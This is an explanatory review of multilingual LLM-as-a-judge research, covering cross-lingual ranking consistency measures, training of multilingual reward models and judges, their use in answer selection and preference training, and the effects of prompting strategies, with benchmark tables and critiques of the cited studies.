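If a judge ranks the same answers in English and Hindi, someone still has to decide how serious a difference between the rankings is. RankC is a measure of this kind. For each j from 1 to n, it takes the share of answers that the two top-j groups have in common. It then averages these shares with weights that fall quickly as j grows:

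RankC = Σ w_j × (answers shared by the two top-j groups / j), where w_j = e^(n−j) / Σ e^(n−k), with k running from 1 to n

For four answers, the weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The top-ranked answer therefore counts most. Suppose the English order is A, B, C, D:

| Hindi order | Difference from English | RankC | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A, B, D, C | Last two swapped | 0.97 | 0.67 |
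| B, A, C, D | First two swapped | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| D, C, B, A | Reversed | 0.09 | −1.00 |

Kendall's tau, which Mahmood and colleagues used to compare rankings of judges, treats a swap of the first two items in a list as no more serious than a swap of the last two. RankC gives more weight to the top of the list. It fits best-of-N sampling better, because swapping the first two answers changes which one the user receives. Tau may be more suitable for a full leaderboard.

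Two unrelated random rankings of four items have an average RankC of about 0.38, so a RankC score has to be compared with this baseline. The baseline changes with the number of items, so scores for lists of different lengths are not directly comparable.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies RankC to question answering. The models ranked possible answers by likelihood instead of judging the quality of written answers. On the four-option questions of MMMLU, RankC between English and the other languages averaged 65% to 67% for three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. These figures show how RankC behaves, but they don't measure how consistently LLM judges rank answers.

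An increase in RankC can be misleading. Qi and colleagues altered the internal representations of Aya Expanse 8B to make its answers more consistent. RankC rose by 26.5 points on MMMLU, but accuracy fell by 27.2 points to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. The model had started to choose the same option letter for nearly every question.

A list judge could fail in the same way. If it always returned A, B, C, D and the answers appeared in the same positions in English and Hindi, its RankC would be a perfect 1. Shuffling the answers separately in each language would reveal this. But a low score could then come from position bias as well as from language, so a researcher would also need to measure how much the ranking changes when the answers are reordered within one language.

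### What English results suggest for other languages

There still seem to be no direct comparisons of pairwise and listwise judging across many languages. Whitehouse and colleagues found an advantage for pairwise over pointwise grading in 47 language varieties but left listwise evaluation to future work. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* puts pairwise comparison and the ranking of longer lists in one category, so its counts don't show how many of the 33 multilingual studies used longer lists.

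In any language, eight answers form 28 pairs, and it is easier for a judge to compare an answer correctly with one rival than with all of them. But the findings that lists have an advantage over single grades and that list rankings are unstable come from English, so applying them to Hindi or Yoruba is an inference.

Ranking a whole list may be harder in some languages than in others. The model behind URM splits Hebrew into more tokens than English, so a list of eight average M-RewardBench answers would grow from about 860 tokens in English to 2,200 in Hebrew. A judge that already struggles with Hebrew would have to keep track of more text, although nobody has shown how much this affects its ranking.

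Lists may also help in multilingual use, because score shifts can cancel out as they do in pairs. *MuRating* (2025), a study of selecting training text, tested GPT-4o on Arabic and Spanish and found that its pairwise judgements varied less between languages than its single scores. A list in one language might have the same benefit, but if the list mixes languages, a judge that favours one of them could rank all the answers in that language higher.

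M-RewardBench can't settle these questions because it has only two answers per prompt. A first test could use existing human ratings from INDOPREF, which has five rated answers to each Indonesian prompt, and CARE, which has rankings of several answers in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. A researcher could give the same judge these answers one at a time, in pairs and as a list, and compare its choices with the human ratings. Reporting ties and invalid rankings separately would show whether a format improves the judgement or only makes the judge more likely to name a winner.

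## How are judges trained for many languages, and do they improve other models?

Most multilingual judges learn largely from answers and grades that another language model wrote, because few languages have enough human labels. This training usually raises benchmark accuracy, especially for small or weak base models. Several teams have used their judges to select answers or train other models, and generally report better output. In most cases, another LLM judge measured the improvement. In the one study that also used human evaluators, they reported a much smaller gain than the LLM judges did.

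### Does training in English carry over?

The simplest approach is to train a reward model on English preferences and use it in other languages. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared this with training in the target language. The researchers machine-translated 86,000 preference pairs from five English datasets into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained a separate reward model on each version, using two multilingual base models with 3 billion parameters, and measured accuracy on translated RewardBench pairs.

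| Test language | Llama 3.2, trained in that language | Llama 3.2, trained in English | Qwen2.5, trained in that language | Qwen2.5, trained in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0% | 79.3% | 75.5% | 78.1% |
| Italian | 73.0% | 79.0% | 75.8% | 79.0% |
| Korean | 67.3% | 71.6% | 68.5% | 72.8% |
| Chinese | 65.6% | 70.2% | 69.4% | 72.2% |

English-trained models did better in all eight comparisons, but much of their advantage in Korean and Chinese came from reasoning pairs. On Chinese pairs, the English-trained Llama model scored 26.7 points higher than the Chinese-trained one on reasoning but 14.0 points lower on ordinary chat. Without the reasoning pairs, both Chinese-trained models would have been 2 to 3 points ahead on average.

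The test also compares original English data with machine translations of it. Errors in the translated code or mathematics could have made the models trained on the translations worse. The results show that English data can work better than its translations, but they don't show that it works better than preferences collected from Korean speakers.

Hong and colleagues propose that English training does the least damage to what the base model already knows. To test this, they gave each reward model the same passages in five languages and recorded its final internal representation of each version, which is a long list of numbers. They then calculated how similar the five lists were from their singular values, σ1 to σ5, where σ1 is the largest:

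f = σ1 / (σ1 + σ2 + σ3 + σ4 + σ5)

The value of f is 1 if the five lists are identical and 0.2 if they have equal length and point in unrelated directions. The English-trained models stayed closest to their base models on this measure, and the Korean-trained models moved furthest towards 1. Hong and colleagues infer that training in languages other than English erases distinctions the reward model needs.

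This evidence is indirect. A high f isn't harmful in itself, because a reward model that represented translations identically would also score them identically, which would be good for consistency. A stronger test would keep the representations from changing during Korean training and check whether accuracy improved.

Transfer also leaves scores in other languages well below those in English. In the same study, ArmoRM, an existing reward model, scored 90.4% in English but 80.1% in Spanish and 69.6% in Chinese.

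Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) found in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* that judges that grade single answers worked better when trained in the target language. They translated 100,000 graded English examples into Spanish and Basque and trained 8-billion-parameter models on one language or all three. The table shows the average correlation between the judges' grades and the reference grades on RECON, a test built much like the training data.

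| Training data | English test | Spanish test | Basque test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Spanish | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Basque | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| All three | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

Training on English helped in Basque, but less than training on Basque did. Combining the languages gave the best results in Spanish and Basque, although the combined dataset was three times as large. The two studies differ in task, base models and translation system, so it isn't clear why they disagree.

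The topic being judged could also matter. When Whitehouse and colleagues trained a judge on only the English part of MENLO, it performed below the baseline across the 47 language varieties. Many MENLO prompts concern local expressions and customs, which a judge can hardly learn from English examples. English is also a small part of the dataset, so this judge probably had far fewer examples to learn from.

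Using a base model adapted to a language can matter more than having training examples in that language. Zubiaga and colleagues trained Latxa, a version of Llama adapted to Basque, as a judge on English examples. It reached a correlation of 0.76 in Basque, compared with 0.72 for an ordinary Llama model trained on Basque examples.

### Native or translated feedback?

A language model, rather than native speakers, can write the "native" training data for a judge. In *M-Prometheus*, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write new material directly in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi for their three judges, which have 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Starting from 1,000 existing rubrics, Claude wrote instructions in each language, five answers meant to deserve grades from 1 to 5, and feedback in English. The team then paired higher-graded answers with lower-graded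 ones to create preference data.

They combined this material with English feedback from an earlier project and 80,000 graded translations, which Claude also wrote. To separate the effects, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on different mixtures:

| Added to the English feedback | MM-Eval | M-RewardBench | Ranking of literary translations (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.6% | 78.2% | 0.28 |
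| Translated feedback, three languages | 62.8% | 78.2% | 0.22 |
| Native feedback, three languages | 64.8% | 76.9% | 0.32 |
| Native feedback, five languages | 66.2% | 77.6% | 0.34 |
| Graded translations | 67.5% | 78.0% | 0.42 |

With three languages, judges trained on native feedback scored 2.0 points higher on MM-Eval than those trained on translated feedback, but 1.4 points lower on M-RewardBench, possibly because M-RewardBench consists of translated pairs. On MM-Eval, native feedback was barely better than English feedback alone. The graded translations helped more, mainly because the judge got better at detecting foreign words in an answer.

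The choice of base model affected accuracy more than any of these mixtures did. With the same English feedback, replacing Mistral 7B with Qwen2.5 7B raised accuracy on M-RewardBench from 64.5% to 78.2%. EuroLLM 9B and Aya Expanse 8B, both built for multilingual use, reached only 72.5% and 73.3%.

The full training mixture produced uneven gains over the base models:

| Size | MM-Eval, before and after training | M-RewardBench, before and after training |
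|---|---|---|
| 3B | 57.9% → 63.8% | 66.7% → 68.3% |
| 7B | 66.1% → 69.7% | 78.0% → 77.5% |
| 14B | 68.2% → 77.3% | 80.8% → 79.5% |

The trained judges were particularly strong on safety, linguistics and foreign words, while the base models remained better at ordinary chat. Newer general models have overtaken the trained judges. In tests by Anugraha and colleagues, Qwen3-14B scored 88.5% on M-RewardBench and 84.3% on MM-Eval with no training as a judge.

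### Which language should a judge reason in?

Anugraha and colleagues trained MR3, a family of judges based on Qwen3 models, on 100,000 examples in 72 languages. GPT-OSS-120B filtered the data and wrote the reasoning that the judges learned to imitate. The team removed examples that the smaller GPT-OSS-20B solved in all five attempts, to focus training on harder cases. Presenting the remaining examples from easiest to hardest worked best.

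| Model | M-RewardBench, before and after training | MM-Eval, before and after training | INDOPREF, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.5% → 87.6% | 80.1% → 82.6% | 68.8% → 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.6% → 88.4% | 82.0% → 84.8% | 72.3% → 72.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 88.5% → 89.2% | 84.3% → 86.1% | 73.2% → 74.1% |

The largest MR3 judge slightly outperformed GPT-OSS-120B on all three benchmarks but gained little over its own base model. On INDOPREF, which has human labels, training added less than 1 point for the two larger models. The same training raised a weaker base model, DeepSeek-R1-14B, from 68.5% to 87.1% on M-RewardBench. Much of the benefit seems to come from making up for the base model's weaknesses.

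The team also compared three language settings: prompt and reasoning both in English, prompt in the answers' language with reasoning in English, and both in the answers' language. They kept only examples that GPT-OSS-120B judged correctly in all three settings, so the training sets had the same content. This makes the comparison fair but excludes examples that the model could judge correctly only when it reasoned in, say, Swahili.

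Judges were most accurate when the prompt and reasoning were both in English, and almost as accurate when only the prompt was translated. They were least accurate when they reasoned in the language of the answers, but training improved their accuracy most in this case. After training, judges reasoning in the language of the answers did better than the base models did with both prompt and reasoning in English.

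Zubiaga and colleagues also found an advantage for English rubrics. When the test rubrics were in English, judges trained with English rubrics reached a correlation of 0.73 with the reference grades, compared with 0.56 for judges trained on fully translated material.

It may still be worth having a judge reason in the user's language. Anugraha and colleagues asked 20 native speakers of 12 languages to rate reasoning in their own language from 1 to 3. MR3 averaged 2.78 for factual correctness and 2.67 for logic, while the untrained Qwen3-14B averaged about 2.1 on both. Several speakers preferred reasoning in their own language to reasoning in English. However, these ratings measure the quality of the explanations, not whether the verdicts are right.

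### Should training reward grades or preferences?

MENLO's human ratings let Whitehouse and colleagues compare two ways of training a judge. In supervised fine-tuning, the judge learned to output the human grades for two answers directly. In reinforcement learning, it wrote out its reasoning before grading and earned a reward that depended on the grades:

R = g(A) + g(B) + p − penalties

Here g is 1 if the judge's grade matches the human grade, 0.5 if it is one point away and 0 otherwise. The preference bonus, p, is 1 if the judge's two grades imply the same win, loss or tie as the human grades. The penalties are for missing grades and formatting errors. If people gave the answers a 4 and a 2, a judge that gives them a 5 and a 2 earns 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5. A judge that gives both a 3 earns 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.

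| Training | Qwen3-4B, macro-F1 | Qwen3-4B, preference accuracy | Llama 4 Scout, macro-F1 | Llama 4 Scout, preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5 | 57.1% | 36.1 | 56.3% |
| Supervised | 33.4 | 53.7% | 44.2 | 60.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 39.4 | 60.0% | 45.6 | 62.6% |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 39.3 | 58.8% | 45.8 | 61.1% |

Reinforcement learning worked better than supervised training for both models. But the supervised examples contained no reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show whether reinforcement learning would work better than supervised training on good reasoning examples. For MR3, which had such examples, Anugraha and colleagues found reinforcement learning less effective.

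The preference bonus improved Qwen3-4B's preference accuracy. With rewards only for exact grades, accuracy was 58.3%. Adding half credit for near misses lowered it to 51.5%, while adding the preference bonus instead raised it to 60.5%. Using both gave 60.0% and the highest macro-F1.

Half credit probably encouraged the judge to hedge. If a judge thinks 3, 4 and 5 are equally likely to be the human grade, each guess earns 1/3 on average when only exact matches count. With half credit for a grade one point off, guessing 4 earns 2/3, while guessing 3 or 5 earns only 1/2. A judge that hedges this way will often give two answers the same grade and miss which one people preferred.

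Whitehouse and colleagues describe the trained Llama 4 Scout as on a par with human annotators, but more than a third of its preferences still differ from the human labels. Results also vary widely by language. The trained Qwen3-4B had a preference accuracy of 82.1% in Turkish and 37.9% in Bengali. With about 38 test pairs per variety, the standard error is around 8 points, so chance could explain small differences between languages but not easily this one. Training brought almost no improvement on localised factuality.

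### What happens on unfamiliar material?

A judge can do well on data that resembles its training examples and fail elsewhere. Zubiaga and colleagues tested for this with FLASK, a set of 2,000 answers with human grades, which they machine-translated into Spanish and Basque. In RECON, as in the training data, the reference grade is the target grade for which GPT-4o generated the answer. The table shows the correlation with the reference grades before and after training on all three languages.

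| Latxa model | Test | English | Spanish | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | RECON | 0.53 → 0.84 | 0.50 → 0.72 | 0.46 → 0.74 |
| 8B | FLASK | 0.30 → 0.39 | 0.19 → 0.26 | 0.21 → 0.31 |
| 70B | RECON | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.71 → 0.86 | 0.75 → 0.83 |
| 70B | FLASK | 0.59 → 0.44 | 0.48 → 0.35 | 0.42 → 0.34 |

(Another table in the paper gives different figures for what seem to be the same models, such as 0.75 instead of 0.46 for the untrained 8B model on RECON in Basque.)

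Training improved both the 8B and 70B models on RECON but made the 70B model worse on FLASK in all three languages. With each round of training, the 70B model gave more answers the top grade. The 8B model also improved on FLASK but remained well behind the untrained 70B model.

M-Prometheus's correlation drops similarly between RECON and FLASK, from 0.83 to 0.34 in English and from 0.69 to 0.23 in Basque. GPT-5.2, which had no special training for the task, reached 0.68 on FLASK in English and 0.61 in Basque. A judge trained on model-written examples may learn how a model writes a deliberately mediocre answer rather than how people grade. FLASK also uses different criteria, which may explain some of the drop. Zubiaga and colleagues tested their judges only on benchmarks and did not use them to improve other models.

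### Does training make verdicts more consistent across languages?

These studies mainly report accuracy or correlation within each language. In Fu and Liu's comparison, multilingual training gave Aya Expanse no clear advantage in consistency. But Aya Expanse is a general chatbot, so this result doesn't show how multilingual training as a judge would affect consistency.

A judge's accuracy sets a minimum for how consistent its verdicts are across languages, but training hardly raised that minimum. The largest MR3 judge errs on about 9% of pairs in English and 11% in the other languages, so it must repeat its English verdict at least 80% of the time, compared with 78% for the untrained Qwen3-14B. Because these are only minimums, actual agreement could have risen or fallen with training.

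The guarantee also doesn't cover comparisons between languages. In the mixed-language test described earlier, M-Prometheus almost always favoured answers in the language of the question. A judge can be more accurate when all the text is in one language and still have this bias.

### Selecting answers

Pombal and colleagues tested whether their judges could improve another model's output. A small Qwen2.5 model wrote 30 answers to each of 500 prompts in French, Chinese and Hindi. Each judge graded the answers one at a time, and the highest-graded answer was selected, with ties broken at random. Llama 3.3 70B then compared the selected answers with those of a larger model, and the team converted the results into an expected win rate over the small model's original answers, where 50% means no improvement.

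| Judge | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5 | 54.3% | 55.9% | 54.6% |
| M-Prometheus | 63.0% | 66.4% | 64.4% |

Training made the judges much more useful for selection, but not all of the improvement came from multilingual data. Training the 7B model on English feedback alone raised the win rate to 61.4%. Adding translated feedback in three languages raised it to 66.5%, and native feedback to 68.7%. A single LLM judge determined all these win rates.

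### Building preference pairs

An evaluator can also label pairs for DPO. Hong and colleagues had Qwen2.5 7B write four answers to each of 10,000 prompts, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, then trained Qwen on those pairs. The pairs chosen by the English-trained reward model raised Qwen's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo most in Spanish, by 9.3 points. That reward model did better than the target-language ones except in Chinese, where the two tied. (The introduction gives an average gain of 9.5% across the four languages, which can't be in percentage points if the largest gain was 9.3.) An LLM judge decided these comparisons too, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on its abilities in each language.

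For CroCo, Zhang and colleagues used the English-trained Skywork reward model in a similar way. The model being trained wrote 64 answers to each prompt. They used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and the answer scoring closest to two standard deviations below the mean for that prompt as the rejected one. Both choices depend only on how the answers to one prompt compare, so score shifts between languages don't affect them if those answers are all in the same language.

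Zhang and colleagues tested the trained models on EuroEval, a collection of tests with known answers. They trained each model either on one language at a time or on all seven together, which gives 14 comparisons per model. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of them, by at most 3.6 points. The paper's text reports gains in 11 of 14 for a smaller Aya model, but its results table shows only 7. Training directly on translated answers, without preferences, lowered scores by up to 11.3 points, a loss that training on preference pairs at least avoided. For open-ended answers, the study uses two LLM judges that partly disagree.

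Anugraha and colleagues used DPO to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They compared MR3 with a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron judge from *HelpSteer3-Preference*.

| Test | Before DPO | With Nemotron | With MR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended answers, English (win rate) | 49.1% | 56.2% | 57.3% |
| Open-ended answers, 23 languages (win rate) | 39.1% | 47.0% | 45.2% |
| General knowledge, 44 languages | 65.0% | 66.1% | 68.8% |
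| Olympiad mathematics, 38 languages | 40.2% | 42.4% | 44.0% |
| AIME 2024 mathematics, 55 languages | 60.8% | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| MATH-100 mathematics, 55 languages | 90.5% | 90.5% | 92.1% |

The win rates may be biased because GPT-4.1 mini both wrote the competing answers and judged the comparisons. The knowledge and mathematics tests have known answers, so their results don't depend on an LLM judge. These results are good evidence that MR3 helped to train a better model, at least on questions of this kind, but they don't measure whether its answers became more natural or polite in each language.

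Cross-lingual ranking preference optimisation (CRPO) changes the training method rather than the judge. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, start with existing English preference pairs and translate them. For a prompt in Bengali, the model learns to rank four answers in this order: good Bengali, good English, bad Bengali, bad English. The ranking loss is:

L = Σ Δ_ij log(1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

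The sum covers every pair in which answer i should rank above answer j. The term s is the implicit reward from DPO, and Δ_ij weights each pair by the two answers' places in the ranking. Another term directly raises the probability of the good Bengali answer.

With a version of GPT-5 as the judge, Llama 3 8B trained with CRPO had a win rate of 53.9% in Bengali over the model before preference training, compared with 34.8% for ordinary DPO. The difference was much smaller in Chinese, where CRPO had a win rate of 62.5% and DPO 60.2%. With Llama 2, even CRPO stayed below 50% in Swahili and Bengali, so the judge preferred the model without preference training. Lee and colleagues also ran tests with known answers, where CRPO usually beat DPO, though sometimes by very little.

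### Reinforcement learning, with a human check

Whitehouse and colleagues used their trained Qwen3-4B judge to improve another copy of Qwen3-4B. The second copy wrote eight answers to each of 3,000 prompts. The judge graded the answers in pairs, and each answer's average grade was its reward. The team left out localised factuality because the judge was weak at it.

LLM judges then compared the trained model with its earlier version in all 47 language varieties. Native speakers made the same comparison in ten varieties, including Arabic, Thai, Tagalog and Brazilian Portuguese.

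| Evaluator | Varieties | Trained model better | Original better | Gain in mean grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, trained on MENLO | 47 | 63.9% | 9.2% | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-32B | 47 | 72.5% | 21.9% | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47 | 77.9% | 11.3% | 1.16 |
| Llama 4 Scout, trained on MENLO | 10 | 69.7% | 9.6% | 0.86 |
| Native speakers | 10 | 55.7% | 35.2% | 0.36 |

People agreed that the trained model was better overall, but they preferred the original far more often than the judges did. In the same ten varieties, the gain measured with Scout was 0.50 points higher than the gain measured with people. The paper's introduction gives the difference as 0.6. That figure may come from comparing the human gain with the three LLM judges' average gain over all 47 varieties, which is 0.93, or 0.57 higher.

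Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that the judges reward an exaggerated version of native-like style. Scout and the judge used for training had learned from the same human ratings, so they could share some mistakes. Shared mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 was not trained on those ratings and its scores showed the largest gain. An LLM judge can therefore correctly detect that a model has improved but overestimate the improvement.

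### Does benchmark accuracy predict these gains?

The selection test for M-Prometheus suggests that a judge's accuracy on multilingual benchmarks is a poor guide to how well it selects answers. The 14B judge was more accurate than the 7B judge on both benchmarks but selected slightly worse answers. Across the study's ten open judges, the correlation between accuracy and win rate after selection, calculated from the published figures, is only 0.12 for MM-Eval and −0.09 for M-RewardBench. It is 0.66 for the ranking of literary translations.

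The format may explain the difference. Judges generally compared two answers on the two benchmarks, but they graded translations and candidate answers one at a time. A judge that compares pairs well may still give many of the 30 candidates tied grades. Ten judges are too few for a firm conclusion, and a test of translations won't suit every use, but a benchmark in the same format as the intended use seems a better starting point.

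Whether training with MR3 or Nemotron works better depends on what is measured. The two judges were almost equal on M-RewardBench (89.2% for MR3 and 89.0% for Nemotron), but MR3 was nearly 10 points ahead on MM-Eval. Training with MR3 gave better results in general knowledge and mathematics, while training with Nemotron gave a higher win rate for open-ended answers in 23 languages. The judge with the higher MM-Eval score therefore gave better training results only on questions with known answers. Son and colleagues also used mathematics problems when they found that MM-Eval predicted how well reward models selected answers.

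LLM judges measured the gains on open-ended tasks, and their errors could also hide a real relationship between the training judge's accuracy and the size of the gain. MENLO's human ratings avoid that problem, but they cover only one training judge, so they can't show whether a more accurate judge would have produced a larger gain.

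## What can be done without training a new judge?

Anyone who uses an existing model as a judge can switch to a stronger model, change the prompt, supply a reference answer or combine several judges. A stronger model can make a large difference, and a reference answer helps most when a question has one correct answer. Prompts are harder to give advice about because a change that improves one judge can make another worse.

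In the test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-6.1 was far more consistent across languages than Qwen3.8-27B. But the ranking of judges may differ between languages. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) compares safety judges in four languages and reports that the best judge in one is not always the best in another. It also reports that models' scores on a multilingual knowledge test did not predict how well they judged safety.

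### Nine prompting strategies and four judges

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) is the broadest test of prompts. It used four open-weight judges (models anyone can download): Aya Expanse 32B, Gemma 3 27B, and the 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The judges graded single answers from 1 to 5 in 27 languages, 18 of them low-resource. They gave over a million scores across 13 datasets covering translation, summarisation, question answering and mathematics.

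| Strategy | What the prompt does |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Gives the instructions and rubric in English |
| Few-shot | Adds graded examples of good and bad answers |
| Prometheus-style | Requires a grade and a short reason for each criterion before the overall grade |
| Chain-of-thought | Requires step-by-step reasoning before the grade |
| Self-consistency | Runs the chain-of-thought prompt three times and takes the most common grade |
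| Role | Casts the judge as an expert evaluator for the task and language |
| Cross-lingual | Keeps the instructions in English, names the answer's language and forbids penalising it |
| Monolingual | Puts the instructions and rubric in the answer's language |
| Trans-Eval | Has the judge translate the answer into English mentally, then grade that version |

Not every strategy suited every task. For example, the researchers did not use chain-of-thought for translation.

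About two-thirds of the answers were human-written references, nearly all of which deserve a high grade, so a prompt that only made a judge more generous would look like an improvement. The published translation prompt also contains the reference translation, so many of the judge's inputs apparently contained the same text twice. These scores show how much a prompt changes a judge's grades, but not whether it helps the judge tell good answers from bad.

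The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores, and the prompting strategy explained 1.2%. The interaction between them, meaning how much a strategy's effect depended on the judge, explained another 5.6%. Part of this interaction comes from Gemma's odd scores with the zero-shot prompt. It gave the reference answers in question answering an average of only 2.29 out of 5, but with the other strategies its grades were in the same range as the other judges'. Almost any change to the prompt would therefore have seemed to help Gemma.

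The remaining third of the answers are better evidence because people had rated their quality. They are machine translations involving eleven African languages. The table shows the Spearman correlation between the judges' grades and the human ratings for four strategies.

| Strategy | Aya | Gemma | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 0.404 | 0.423 | 0.415 | 0.366 | 0.402 |
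| Cross-lingual | 0.326 | 0.406 | 0.398 | 0.335 | 0.366 |
| Monolingual | 0.219 | 0.455 | 0.414 | 0.356 | 0.361 |
| Trans-Eval | 0.244 | 0.331 | 0.266 | 0.250 | 0.273 |

Role prompting worked best for Aya and the larger Qwen model, tied with monolingual prompting for the smaller Qwen model, and came second for Gemma. The role prompt names the two languages and a professional scheme for classifying translation errors, so the gain may come from those details rather than from calling the judge an expert.

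Mehrabi and colleagues report a higher average for role prompting, 0.483, but this includes English summaries and a second set of translations. They describe these translations as English in the text and as English to German in a figure caption. The study has no human ratings outside English for summaries, question answering or mathematics.

### Which language should the instructions be in?

Compared with zero-shot prompting, monolingual prompting raised Gemma's average grade by 0.83 points but lowered Aya's by 0.32 and the two Qwen models' by 0.20 and 0.10. Gemma's low starting point probably explains much of its rise, although monolingual prompting also gave Gemma its highest correlation with the human ratings.

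Aya's loss came almost entirely from four languages: Yoruba (−2.16), Hausa (−1.56), Swahili (−1.20) and Persian (−1.19). Its average change across the other 15 languages was close to zero. A poor translation could have caused part of the loss in Yoruba, since native speakers checked only some of the translated prompts. But it can't explain all of it, because the Qwen models' Yoruba grades hardly changed with the same prompt.

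English instructions also did better in studies by Zubiaga and colleagues and by Anugraha and colleagues. Zubiaga and colleagues found this even for judges trained on translated rubrics, but specially trained judges provide only indirect evidence about ordinary models.

In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) had six ordinary low-cost models from three companies judge emotional-support dialogues using Korean and English rubrics. The rubrics covered 12 criteria, such as whether the counsellor asks about the situation before giving advice. Each criterion came in four forms. The affirmative and negated forms had the same meaning, as did the forms with a condition and with an exception.

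Judges from different companies agreed with each other less when the rubrics were in Korean (an average kappa of 0.687) than when they were in English (0.745). In a set of short test cases, the gap was small for affirmative items (0.83 against 0.89) and large for negated ones (0.51 against 0.78). One negated item required the counsellor not to end the last turn without a summary. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had given a summary, but still marked the Korean version of the item as violated. It got the affirmative Korean version and both English versions right.

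Han and Kim measured only consistency, and Claude wrote the rubrics without human review. Some of the negated Korean items may be awkward enough to confuse people too. Still, a team that needs a Korean rubric can easily write "ends with a summary" instead of a double negative. Using a stronger model also helps. In the short cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave different verdicts on Korean items with the same meaning 3.8% of the time, compared with 24.3% for GPT-5.4 nano.

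English instructions are therefore a sensible starting point, but Gemma's results show they are not best for every judge. The wording of the rubric matters too, and in MENLO a full rubric helped more with single answers than with pairs. Adding an instruction not to favour any language is unlikely to be enough, because Yin included one and translation into Chinese still changed some verdicts from every judge. Yin suggests trying bilingual rubrics but did not test them.

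### Translating the answers into English first

If a judge is weak in Swahili, a developer can translate the question and answer into English and have the judge evaluate the translation. This may work for a mathematics solution or a factual claim, where only the meaning matters. It is a poor way to judge the quality of Swahili writing, because a good translator tends to produce good English even from a badly written original.

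| Original | Problem | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| "Ich habe gestern ins Kino gegangen." (German) | Grammar: the verb needs "bin", not "habe" | "I went to the cinema yesterday." |
| "¿Puedes esperar un momento?" (Spanish) | Register: too informal for a letter to a client | "Can you wait a moment?" |
| "O ônibus chega às oito." (Portuguese) | Dialect: Brazilian wording for a reader in Portugal, who would expect "autocarro" | "The bus arrives at eight." |

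A judge given only the English translation cannot detect these problems. The translator can also introduce errors, and the judge may then penalize the answer for them.

Trans-Eval had the lowest average correlation with human ratings in the study by Mehrabi and colleagues. This was a hard test for it because the rubric included fluency in the target language. The judge also did the translation in the same prompt, so the result doesn't show how well a separate translation system would work.

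Trans-Eval did make the grades more uniform across languages. For translation tasks, the coefficient of variation between languages (the standard deviation of their average grades divided by the mean) was 0.086, compared with 0.137 for zero-shot prompting. Some of the variation it removed may have been real differences in quality. A developer who wants comparable scores could therefore improve this measure while making the judge agree less with people.

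### Asking for reasoning and giving examples

Reasoning tends to make judges more consistent. In a matched set of Han and Kim's cases, writing a rationale before the verdict raised agreement between judges from 0.55 to 0.64 with Korean rubrics and from 0.71 to 0.78 with English ones. Fu and Liu also found that explanations made GPT-4o's grades more consistent across languages.

Mehrabi and colleagues report that chain-of-thought had the lowest coefficient of variation of any strategy, 0.036, compared with 0.135 for zero-shot. However, chain-of-thought was not tested on translations, so this compares summaries alone with summaries and translations together. For summaries alone, the figures are 0.021 for chain-of-thought and 0.031 for zero-shot. In mathematics, chain-of-thought grades were 0.54 points higher in English than in low-resource languages, but with only eight problems per language,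 this gap could easily be due to chance.

A consistent judge can still disagree with people, and reasoning did not reliably improve agreement with people in the tests by Mikhailov and colleagues. When asked for reasons, all twelve judges had a lower macro-F1 if they assessed each criterion in a separate call than if they assessed all five together. A developer who wants reasons can therefore save calls by asking for every criterion at once, at least with judges like these.

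Graded examples seem to help less. In Han and Kim's test, adding one good and one bad example raised agreement on negated items from 0.51 to 0.56 in Korean and from 0.78 to 0.85 in English, so the gap between the languages remained. In Mehrabi and colleagues' study, average grades were 0.10 points higher in English than in low-resource languages, both with and without examples. Three graded examples also had little effect on preference accuracy in MENLO.

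### Giving the judge an English reference answer

A reference answer makes judging easier because the judge no longer has to solve the problem. *Gained in Translation* gives GPT-4o-mini two answers to a question in a language such as Telugu, along with a correct solution in English. The model picks the answer closer in meaning to the English solution, which mostly requires checking a translation.

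The researchers used this judge to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems in 18 languages, including English, Chinese, Telugu, Swahili and Yoruba. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and the judge compared every pair in both orders. The result for each pair was the average of the two comparisons:

result for A against B = [P(A wins when A comes first) + P(A wins when B comes first)] / 2

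If the judge picks whichever answer comes first both times, A and B each get (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, so a preference for the first position gives neither an advantage. Each answer's average result against the other seven became part of its reward. Judging every pair of the eight answers in both orders took 56 judgements per problem. The model also earned rewards for a correct final answer, the right format and writing mostly in the right language.

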